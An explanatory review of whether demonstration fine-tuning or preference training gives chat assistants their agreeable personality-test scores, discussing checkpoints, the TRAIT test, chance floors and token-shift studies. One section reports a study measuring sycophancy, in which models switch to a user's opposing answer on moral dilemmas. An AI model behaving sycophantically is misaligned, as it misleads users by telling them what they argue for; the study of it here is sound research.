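# Whether demonstrations or preference training give chat assistants their agreeable personality scores

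## The stages of assistant training and the two explanations

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model trained in several stages. The first stage uses an enormous amount of ordinary text, and the later ones use much less data to teach the model to behave like a helpful assistant. When researchers give finished assistants a personality test, the assistants tend to score as agreeable, conscientious and calm. The models they are built from often do not, so some part of the later training seems to change the scores. The two obvious candidates are the stage in which the model learns to imitate example replies and the following stage, which trains it to produce replies that raters prefer. A developer who wanted a different profile would need to know which stage is responsible in order to decide whether to change the examples or the ratings.

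### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz. At this point and at later ones, developers save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), called checkpoints.

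The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example replies. Training raises the probability that the model produces the example reply. Meta began with public demonstrations, found many of them lacking in variety and quality, and collected 27,540 of its own, with annotators writing both the prompts and the answers. The model was trained to reproduce only the answers, so it learned to imitate the annotators' replies but not their prompts. In one demonstration, the user demands a brutal roast, with swearing. The annotator's reply declines, calls intentionally hurting someone unacceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. Thousands of replies in that tone could plausibly teach the model a temperament. The resulting model, called the SFT checkpoint, is already a usable assistant. When the Llama 2 team compared 180 human-written answers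 with samples from the model, it often found the samples competitive.

Preference training uses data in which a rater has chosen between two replies to the same prompt. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read replies from two variants of the model, picked one and said how much better it was. Their guidelines covered helpfulness and safety. They produced over 1.4 million comparisons, roughly fifty for every demonstration. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by predicting the raters' choices. The chat model then writes replies, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO also saves work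 because it needs no fresh replies during training. Either method produces a preference-trained checkpoint.

SFT and RLHF partly overlap. In the first rounds of RLHF for Llama 2 Chat, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score, and fine-tuned the model on it much as in SFT. Meta added a reinforcement learning algorithm only in the last rounds. It also trained the smaller Llama 2 Chat models on answers generated by the largest one and selected by the reward model. Although these methods use imitation, they belong with preference training because raters' choices determine what the model imitates.

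Newer models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. The model is trained on prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions with precise constraints, and it receives a reward only if the program confirms that its answer is correct. A correct answer receives the same reward whether the reply is warm or curt, so RLVR seems unlikely to be the source of an agreeable manner. But this reasoning is weaker for the most recent training recipes, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended this stage to general chat and to prompts without a checkable answer.

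### The traits and the agreeable profile

Psychologists most often describe personality on five dimensions, the Big Five. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, break each into narrower facets. Agreeableness takes in trust, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Conscientiousness is a matter of order, dutifulness, self-discipline and deliberation, and neuroticism of anxiety, hostility, depression and vulnerability. Extraversion covers warmth, sociability, assertiveness and the search for excitement; openness covers fantasy, aesthetic feeling and an interest in ideas. A separate scheme, the Dark Triad, deals with three socially unwelcome traits:

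- Machiavellianism: a cynical view of the world, lack of morality and strategic manipulation of others.
- Narcissism: grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority.
- Psychopathy: impulsivity, thrill-seeking, low empathy and low anxiety.

Compliance is one of the facets of agreeableness, and an assistant's job is mostly to do what the user asks. Any training that teaches a model to follow instructions might therefore raise its agreeableness score a little, even if nobody intended to shape its personality.

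Lee and colleagues built a test called TRAIT with 8,000 questions. Each describes a situation and offers four actions, two typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. The TRAIT score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks a high-trait action, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. The team treats personality as an observable pattern in behaviour and does not claim that a score reveals an inner cause. This definition is enough for the question about training stages.

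Five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude, averaged 78.3 on agreeableness, compared with 66.7 for four base models. The assistants also averaged higher on conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7) and lower on the Dark Triad (9.3 against 27.0). We can call the combination of high agreeableness and conscientiousness with low neuroticism and low dark traits the agreeable profile. But the assistants were less open than the base models (56.3 against 67.8) and less extraverted (32.8 against 46.9). Lee and colleagues compare the pattern to what people want in a good teaching assistant.

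These averages show a gap between base models and assistants, but not what causes it. The assistants include GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude without their base models, and two of the four base models are included without an assistant made from them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between companies, model sizes or pretraining data. Even comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would show only the combined effect of the training stages. Separating their effects requires testing the same model after each stage.

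### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a base model scores 60 on agreeableness and the finished assistant scores 85. If demonstrations set the profile, the SFT checkpoint should already score close to 85. If preference training sets it, the SFT checkpoint should still score close to 60. Real scores may well fall between the two, or the answer may differ from trait to trait, in which case the question is how much each stage contributes.

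*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same stage-by-stage design on seven model families to study cooperation in repeated games instead of personality. It had copies of each checkpoint play one another for 200 rounds and measured how far cooperation fell when players could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two. The average fall was about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for SFT checkpoints and 11 for checkpoints with further preference or reward training. Most of the change was present after SFT and a smaller part came later, which is the pattern personality scores would show if they came mainly from demonstrations.

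Such a result would count against the reward explanation only if the preference training was strong enough to change the model. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores before and after DPO for the 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, a set of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 2. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges open-ended replies, rose from 73.9 to 85.1 per cent, and its share of toxic outputs on another benchmark fell from 7.0 to 0.5 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, changed by 0.3 points. DPO clearly changed how the model talks, so a lack of training effect cannot explain why Lee and colleagues found that its trait scores barely changed over the same step.

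The test cannot fully settle the question, whatever its result. What preference training rewards varies between model families. Meta's raters judged helpfulness and safety, while Ettinger and colleagues chose part of their preference data to encourage short answers in OLMo 3, Ai2's 2025 family. Agreeableness scores that stay flat during preference training in one family therefore do not show that it has no effect in another. Even if scores jump at SFT, preference training could still have contributed, because many demonstrations come from chat models that had already been through it.

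A third possibility is that pretraining already supplies the profile. If it supplied the whole profile, a base model would score about the same as the finished assistant, and the averages above are evidence against that, at least for the dark traits. They give some support to the idea that pretraining supplies part of it. The base models scored 81.7 on conscientiousness and 27.0 on the Dark Triad, both far from the 50 that random answers would give and in the same direction as the assistant's scores. It is also possible that the base model has learned the agreeable character as one of many it can produce, and that later training only makes it the default. This predicts the same low-then-high scores as the demonstration explanation, so trait scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

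Two recent studies examine that gap. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and adding it strengthens the trait in the model's replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took such vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and applied them to its SFT checkpoint. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no reliable effect, but those from about 3 trillion tokens on raised a judge's rating of the trait by 8.5 to 13 points. So the SFT model still responds to a direction that formed well before fine-tuning. This fits the weaker form, though a model can respond to a direction for a trait without tending to display that trait on its own.

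The other study, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), tracked how OLMo 3 appraises emotional situations at different stages of training. The model's representations of different emotions became more distinct mainly during midtraining, a late part of base-model training on selected data, and barely changed in later stages. The study examined concepts of emotion rather than the model's own traits, so it shows only that some psychological features can form before SFT. OLMo 3 is also a difficult test of claims about raw text, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining. If the base model is agreeable, that might come from web text or from those early instructions.

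### Which checkpoints exist

Testing these predictions requires an SFT checkpoint, the version between the base model and the final chat model. Meta did not release one for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues list only the base model and Llama 2 Chat, each with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers have released their SFT checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces the exact sequence of checkpoints for Zephyr and for most of Ai2's models, and Lee and colleagues name the checkpoints of the first OLMo. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

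| Family | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Preference-trained checkpoint | RLVR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | none | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | none |
| Tulu 2 (Ai2, 2023) | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Tulu 2 | Tulu 2+DPO | none |
| Zephyr (Hugging Face, 2023) | Mistral 7B | Mistral-7B-SFT, alpha and beta | Zephyr-7B, alpha and beta (DPO) | none |
| OLMo (Ai2, 2024) | OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B SFT | OLMo 7B Instruct | none |
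| Tulu 3 (Ai2, 2024) | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu 3 DPO | Tulu 3 |
| OLMo 2 (Ai2, 2024–25) | OLMo 2: 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 DPO | OLMo 2 Instruct |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | OLMo 3: 7B, 32B | OLMo 3 Instruct SFT | OLMo 3 Instruct DPO | OLMo 3 Instruct |

Tulu 2 substitutes for the stage that Meta did not release. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu 2 7B* lists Llama 2 7B as the starting point, and its *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 7B* describes the DPO version as a strong alternative to Llama 2 Chat. However, Ivison and colleagues used 326,154 demonstrations, many of them written by OpenAI's models, while Meta used 27,540 from human annotators. For preference training, they applied DPO to a public dataset called UltraFeedback, while Meta ran repeated rounds of RLHF on its own raters' choices. Tulu 2 can therefore show what demonstrations can do to the Llama 2 base model,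 but not how much of Llama 2 Chat's profile came from Meta's demonstrations and how much from its raters.

The later Ai2 families suit the question better because a single developer releases both the data and the weights. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, published thousands of intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2, so researchers can follow a trait both during and after pretraining. OLMo 3 adds a branch called RL-Zero, which applies RLVR directly to the base model, with no SFT stage. Researchers can use it as a rough check on whether reinforcement learning alone changes trait scores, although its rewards mostly concern mathematics, code and instruction following and don't reflect raters' preferences about manners. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a newer open family from another developer, also with base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints.

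## Testing a base model and a chat model with the same questions

Comparing checkpoints only works if the test measures the same thing in each. Personality questionnaires are written for people, who can be expected to answer the questions, but language models often don't. A base model may continue the text instead of choosing an option, while a chat model may reply that it is an AI and has no personality to describe. When two checkpoints get different scores, training may have changed a trait or only made the model better at taking the test.

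### Refusals and non-answers

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short self-descriptions, which people rate on a five-point scale. IPIP-NEO is a similar questionnaire with 300 items. When Lee and colleagues gave a chat version of Mistral 7B the statement "You are talkative", the model replied that it had no personal preferences or emotions and so could not answer. When eight models could answer freely, such refusals made up 53.9 per cent of responses to the BFI and 49.5 per cent to IPIP-NEO. A multiple-choice format lowered the rates only to 30.8 and 28.1 per cent.

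Refusals complicate the comparison because their number changes between training stages. Lee and colleagues tried three prompt wordings on the 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2. The SFT checkpoint refused every BFI item under the first wording, 55 per cent under the second and 11 per cent under the third. The DPO checkpoint refused at least 95 per cent under all three. Dropping the refusals under the third wording would mean comparing the average of 39 answers from the SFT checkpoint with the average of 2 from the DPO checkpoint. DPO clearly made this model more likely to refuse to describe itself, but a refusal is not evidence of either high or low agreeableness.

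Base models' scores can also mislead because their answers are inconsistent. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports that instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, a Google model, answered questionnaires much more reliably than the base model. If a model agrees with both "I am considerate" and "I am often rude", the two ratings cancel out and the model looks moderately agreeable, even though it may not have responded to the content of either statement.

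### How TRAIT works

Lee and colleagues designed TRAIT to reduce these problems. They took 71 items from the BFI and a short Dark Triad questionnaire and used GPT-4 to expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant, turned each into a scenario with a question, and wrote two high-trait and two low-trait answers for each one. This produced 8,000 questions, about 1,000 for each of the eight traits. Two people with psychology training judged, for 200 items, whether an answer was typical of people high or low in the trait. Their judgements matched the intended label 97.5 per cent of the time.

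In these scenarios, models give advice instead of describing themselves, which probably explains why they seldom refuse. In one version of the prompt, the model has to choose the suggestion it would like to give. Assistants ordinarily give advice, so their choices are reasonable evidence of their manner. But the format also favours a model that has learned what good advice looks like. For example, a typical high-conscientiousness option is to draw up a detailed plan, and a model may choose it because it resembles a good answer.

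Lee and colleagues score a model using the probabilities it assigns to the four option labels as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. They do this twice, swapping the positions of the high and low options, and average each option's two probabilities. The option with the highest average counts as the model's choice. They then repeat the test with two other prompt wordings and report the mean of the three scores. This method produces a score even when a base model would most likely have started a new paragraph or a chat model would have refused.

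In one of the agreeableness questions, a user is going to a deeply emotional play with Kyeria, who is reserved about showing feelings in public. The user asks how to handle their own emotional response. The table paraphrases the four options and adds invented probabilities to show how the scoring works.

| Option | Level | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently share your feelings after the play | high | A: 0.45 | B: 0.30 | 0.375 |
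| Watch as usual; Kyeria's comfort is not your job | low | B: 0.25 | A: 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Keep a handkerchief ready and stay discreet | high | C: 0.20 | D: 0.10 | 0.150 |
| Warn Kyeria that you will be emotional | low | D: 0.10 | C: 0.20 | 0.150 |

This imaginary model prefers option A in both orders. The first order alone would give a high-agreeableness answer, and the second alone a low one. After averaging, the considerate reply scores higher, 0.375 to 0.325. If the model ignored the content of the options and gave each letter a fixed probability, the first two rows would tie, so a habit of picking A cannot by itself raise or lower the score.

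The score also ignores how strong a preference is. A model that favours the high-trait option on every question scores 100, whether it leans very slightly towards that option or is certain every time. Real models are less consistent across questions. GPT-4 averages 85.5 on agreeableness, but it chose the blunt warning on this question after picking considerate options for the other four scenarios based on the same description.

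### How stable the answers are

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the older questionnaires on the same eight models. They measured how often a model refused to answer, and how often its answer changed to a different level of the trait when they altered something that should not affect it. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The TRAIT column covers its Big Five questions.

| | BFI | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT |
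|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, free answer | 53.9 | 49.5 | 3.1 |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Answer changes with prompt wording | 37.2 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Answer changes with option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 33.5 |
| Answer changes with paraphrase | 22.9 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

TRAIT nearly eliminates refusals and roughly halves the effect of option order, but it handles paraphrases no better than the older tests. On average, models still change a third of their answers when the options swap places. The rate varies widely between models. It was 19.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 50.3 per cent for the chat version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, which is about the rate expected from choosing at random between high and low.

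Lee and colleagues also told models to act as if they were high or low in a trait, then checked whether the score moved in the right direction. It did in 77.5 per cent of cases on TRAIT's Big Five questions, compared with 45.0 per cent on the BFI and 40.0 per cent on IPIP-NEO. So TRAIT scores do reflect differences in how a model behaves, at least when the model has been explicitly told to behave differently.

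However, all eight models in these comparisons had already been through SFT or more. The figures show that TRAIT works reasonably well on assistants, but they are little evidence of how well it works on base models, which are also part of every comparison in question. The best available evidence on base models is how much their scores vary between the three prompt wordings. The base version of Gemma 2B scored 52.0, 74.3 and 49.2 on agreeableness, whereas GPT-4 stayed between 83.7 and 87.8. Depending on the wording, a researcher who used only one could have found that the base Gemma model had no leaning or that it was almost as agreeable as some finished assistants.

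Wording can also change an assistant's scores. The third wording, which contains only the question, the four options and the word "Answer", sometimes produces very different results from the other two. GPT-3.5 scored below 1 on psychopathy under the first two wordings and 28.5 under the third. For the first OLMo, the wording even changes the direction of the training effect. Psychopathy fell from 66.9 in the base model to 22.2 in the preference-trained model under the first wording, and from 53.4 to 21.3 under the second, but rose from 60.1 to 74.0 under the third. The average across the three wordings fell from 60.1 to 39.2, so the rise under the third isn't visible in it. A change between checkpoints is much more convincing if it appears under all three wordings.

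### The chance floor

A model that answers at random scores about 50, and with 1,000 independent questions per trait, chance would rarely move the score below 47 or above 53. Random answering therefore makes a model look average on every trait, including psychopathy. Any training that teaches the model to read the scenario and choose between the options can move its scores away from 50 without changing its underlying preferences.

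Base OLMo 7B's results look a lot like this. Its average scores on the eight traits run from 40.2 for neuroticism to 60.2 for conscientiousness, which is too far from 50 for pure chance but close enough to suggest that the model often fails to respond to the content. Its preference-trained version scores 66.7 on agreeableness, 11 points above the base model's 55.7, but this difference may not be a gain in agreeableness if the base model was often not responding to the content.

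A simple calculation shows why that could be wrong. Suppose a checkpoint answers a share *a* of the questions based on their content and guesses on the rest, and that it would score *t* if it answered all of them based on content. Its expected score is then 50 + *a*(*t* − 50). If the base model already had the assistant's inclination, with *t* at 66.7, but acted on it in only 34 per cent of questions, it would score 55.7, which is what Lee and colleagues measured. The scores alone therefore cannot rule out that training taught the model to answer the questions without changing its agreeableness.

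But guessing can only pull a score towards 50, not past it. OLMo's narcissism score is 54.7 in the base model and 23.4 in the preference-trained one, and guessing can't turn an inclination of 23.4 into a score above 50. Unlike psychopathy, narcissism also falls under each of the three wordings. So guessing can explain OLMo's change in agreeableness, but the change in narcissism must also involve a different preference or a different way of reading the options.

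The objection is also much weaker for other base models. Base Mistral 7B averages 73.8 on agreeableness, 18.2 on neuroticism and 11.9 on psychopathy. It could not get these scores by guessing, so it must already respond to the content of most questions. This makes it harder to attribute later changes in its scores to the model learning the format.

Llama 2 7B, the starting point for Tulu 2, is somewhere in between. It scores 53.2 on agreeableness and 48.1 on psychopathy, both close to chance, but 75.6 on conscientiousness. The model may be able to take the test but have no leaning on agreeableness, in which case a later rise would be a real change. Or it may choose the conscientious options for superficial reasons, such as their being more detailed, and mostly guess elsewhere. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the three prompt wordings gave similar conscientiousness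 scores, from 73.3 to 77.9. Low sensitivity to option order in the base model would support it further, but Lee and colleagues measured that only for the later checkpoints.

Across a small group of models, Lee and colleagues found that agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with scores on common capability benchmarks, while narcissism and Machiavellianism fell, with some correlations stronger than 0.9. We would expect this if better models were simply better at taking the test. But the most capable models, such as GPT-4, had probably also had the most assistant training, and with so few models we can't separate the two influences. A cleaner test would check whether, across checkpoints of one model, trait scores change at the same time as the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

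### Six pairs of base and chat models

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) went back to questionnaires and tried to deal with unstable answers through repetition. They tested six base models, each with its instruction-tuned counterpart: two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

The team gave the models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. They ran each item three times with every combination of three system prompts (one empty, one describing a helpful assistant and one telling the model to respond to instructions) and three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. This produced 27 outputs per item. The base models' version of the prompt ended in "My rating is" so that the natural continuation would be a number. This is a sensible way to get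 answers from a base model, but it means the base and chat models were not given quite the same test.

Han and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that used the trait scores to estimate the odds that a set of answers came from a chat model rather than a base model. A positive coefficient means that higher scores on the trait raise those odds. They also used Levene's test, which checks whether scores vary more in one group than in another.

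| Trait | Coefficient | p-value | p-value for difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.041 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.739 | below 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.089 | 0.006 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Chat models were thus more open and agreeable and less neurotic than base models. With the other traits held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in agreeableness roughly doubles the odds that the answers came from a chat model. The evidence for this is thin, though, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreeableness coefficient runs from 0.03 to 1.44. Han and colleagues also describe the coefficients as if they were differences between the groups, with chat models about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness. But a logistic coefficient indicates how well a trait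 helps to tell the groups apart once the other traits are known, so the size of the difference in openness remains unclear.

The results only partly match those from TRAIT. Chat models scored higher than base models on agreeableness in both tests. On TRAIT, however, they were less open and more conscientious, whereas Han and colleagues found them more open, with no clear difference in conscientiousness. Some of this could be because the studies tested different models, but Lee and colleagues also found that questionnaires and TRAIT gave conflicting scores for the same models. A chat model that describes itself as curious and imaginative may still recommend the safe choice when a user asks for advice. Agreeableness is the safer trait for comparing training stages because it rises on both kinds of test.

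Chat models' answers also had significantly lower variance for four of the Big Five traits and for self-regulation. Han and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the reduction. In their introduction they report 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation, but in a figure caption they report that the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, fell by 60 to 66 per cent across traits. Agreeableness was the one Big Five trait with no significant change in variance. This counts slightly against the idea that agreeableness rose only because the answers became less random, although six pairs are too few to exclude a moderate reduction.

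The summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* describes self-reported personality after training as more stable, more internally consistent and more socially desirable. Greater stability is not necessarily evidence about a model's traits, since a model that gave every statement a 5 would be perfectly stable. Learning to reply with a single number in the requested format would also reduce variance, whatever the model's personality.

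Internal consistency has a similar weakness. In chat models, higher self-regulation went with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness scores and lower neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. Base models showed clear links only for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Han and colleagues interpret the chat models' pattern as a more consolidated profile, but it could equally come from a general tendency to give answers that make the model look good. A model will appear more self-disciplined, friendlier and calmer in runs where this tendency is stronger, so its scores will correlate even if they don't reflect separate traits.

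The main limitation is that Han and colleagues compare models only before and after all post-training, so their results cannot separate the effects of demonstrations (SFT) from those of preference training. They use "instructional alignment" for everything that happens after pretraining, including instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO. For the OLMo 2 pair, at least, they could have added the intermediate checkpoints.

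### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

Questionnaires would be useful despite these problems if models that describe themselves as agreeable also behaved agreeably. Han and colleagues tested this on twelve chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure risk-taking, they had the models decide how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where most cards earn points and a bad one ends the game. They used a word-sorting task to measure stereotyping, and factual questions with two requests for a confidence rating to measure overconfidence and consistency. For sycophancy, the models answered a moral dilemma with yes or no and then saw it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the team counted how often the models switched to the user's answer.

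Psychological research suggests which traits should go with which behaviours in people. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the human direction, about what chance would give. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82 per cent of its associations in the expected direction, and was the only model reliably above chance. Agreeableness, which should go with giving in to others, had no consistent link to sycophancy. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the smaller models and more among the larger ones. Both results were significant, but they nearly cancel out when averaged over all twelve models.

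Prompting the models to be agreeable produced the same split between self-reports and behavior. Their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, with coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the prompting method, but the coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32. Prompting can therefore change a model's self-reported agreeableness while barely affecting its sycophancy. Training could do the same, and a questionnaire given before and after SFT would not reveal that the behavior had barely changed.

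These results may make the gap look larger than it is. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, points out that broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. A friendly person, for example, may still refuse to change their mind about a moral dilemma. The follow-up compares the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which measures the intention to do one particular thing and predicts human behaviour better. A weak link between agreeableness and sycophancy therefore does not by itself show that a model's self-description is uninformative. In the original study, Han and colleagues ran the behavioural tasks only on chat models, so their results cannot show whether assistant training strengthens or weakens the link.

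TRAIT avoids part of the problem because it records what a model would recommend in a situation instead of how it describes itself. But choosing from four prepared options is still quite different from ordinary conversation, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open-ended replies or longer dialogues. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue that personality tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in language models. They checked the models' test responses against six defining characteristics of personality and found that none was fully met. This is a serious objection to saying that an assistant has an agreeable personality in the human sense. It matters less for a comparison of training stages, which only needs a stable pattern in the model's choices at every checkpoint. That comparison is least reliable for the base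 model, where it is hardest to tell whether a low score reflects the trait or poor answering.

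## How training on demonstrations gives a base model one character

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but computes the loss only on the tokens of the example replies. Nothing in the procedure refers to personality, so a trait can change at this stage only if the example replies share a manner and the model learns it.

### The loss on a single reply

A model writes a reply one token at a time. The probability of the whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, start from this factorisation. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum:

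*L* = −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the example reply, and *p* is the probability the model currently gives each token. A token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while an improbable one adds a lot.

Suppose a user asks why their bread didn't rise, and the example reply is "Sorry to hear that. Your yeast may be old." The table gives invented probabilities for a base model and their natural logarithms.

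| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| to | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| hear | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| that | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Your | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| yeast | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| may | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| be | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| old | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The total loss is about 15.2. The sympathetic opening accounts for 7.9, slightly more than the advice, and the word "Sorry" alone accounts for 6.2 of that. The loss is calculated the same way for polite phrases as for information, so training on a closing offer of further help makes that offer more likely too.

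Each training step changes the weights to reduce this loss. The model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the raw score of the example token with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is 0.998 for "Sorry" and only 0.10 for "hear". The base model can already continue a reply that begins with "Sorry to", so it mostly has to learn to begin that way.

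Because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to 1, making "Sorry" more likely leaves less probability for other openings, such as a blunt "Because" or a second question from the user. SFT can therefore make rude replies rarer without any examples of them marked as bad.

This also suggests how thousands of replies by different writers could produce a single manner. The advice about yeast is useful for very few other prompts, but a sympathetic opening suits many. Across the dataset, a tone that the replies share changes the weights in the same direction each time, while their content changes them in a different direction for each prompt.

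The loss doesn't fully explain why SFT would raise a model's agreeableness score, because demonstrations rarely look like TRAIT's multiple-choice questions. A model could learn to write "Sorry to hear that" and still recommend the inconsiderate option. If its score does rise during SFT, the model has generalised from how an assistant talks to what an assistant would advise. Researchers disagree about how this happens.

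SFT may either install the character, by building a general habit of considerate advice from many considerate examples, or select it from the many characters that the model learned to write in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues draw a related distinction for training in general, between making a model capable of new behaviour and adjusting behaviour it is already capable of, and say that SFT can do either.

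### A thousand examples and a few changed words

The selection account became popular with *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts with replies, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others itself. It varied the prompts but kept the replies in one style, that of a helpful AI assistant, which should make a shared tone easiest to learn.

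*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that the LIMA team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. Human judges found LIMA's reply as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43 per cent of cases, according to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on automated literature reviews. This is LIMA's best-known result, and it is impressive for a dataset about 4 per cent the size of Meta's 27,540 demonstrations. It shows that a thousand examples can produce a serviceable assistant, but the judges were comparing the quality of replies, so we can't tell from their judgements whether a thousand examples also produce the agreeable profile.

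Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and chat models token by token. They had the chat model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

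Across 1,000 examples comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version, 77.7 per cent of token positions were unshifted and 92.2 per cent were either unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic: "Thank" and "Hello" at the start of a reply, "Great" before "question", "sorry" and "cannot" in refusals, and "Remember" before closing advice. Differences were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the reply went on. Given "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could produce a fluent answer by itself.

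Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models tuned with SFT only, Vicuna 7B and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Tuning shifted only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens in each of the three pairs, and many of the shifted tokens were the same across pairs. (The averages above imply 7.8 per cent for Llama 2, so the figures don't quite agree.) Polite openings and refusals appear without any preference training of the model itself, although the demonstrations may have come from a model that had received it.

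The high rate of agreement is weaker evidence for selection than it looks. At each position, the base model continues a reply that the chat model has already made polite, so its agreement doesn't show that it would have been polite on its own. Grammar also nearly determines many tokens, like "to" after "Sorry". A few tokens can determine the character of a whole reply, as when "cannot" replaces "can". TRAIT scores depend on the first token of the answer, the option label, and Lin and colleagues found the largest differences at that position. A small share of shifted tokens is therefore compatible with a large change in trait scores.

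The same team also tried to turn a base model into an assistant without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example exchanges before every question. On 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. URIAL leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot have trained anything new into the models. But Lin and colleagues had rewritten the three example replies to be engaging and polite, having noticed that people liked this in ChatGPT. Their result therefore shows that a base model can keep up the assistant's manner once it has seen it, but not that it would choose that manner for an assistant.

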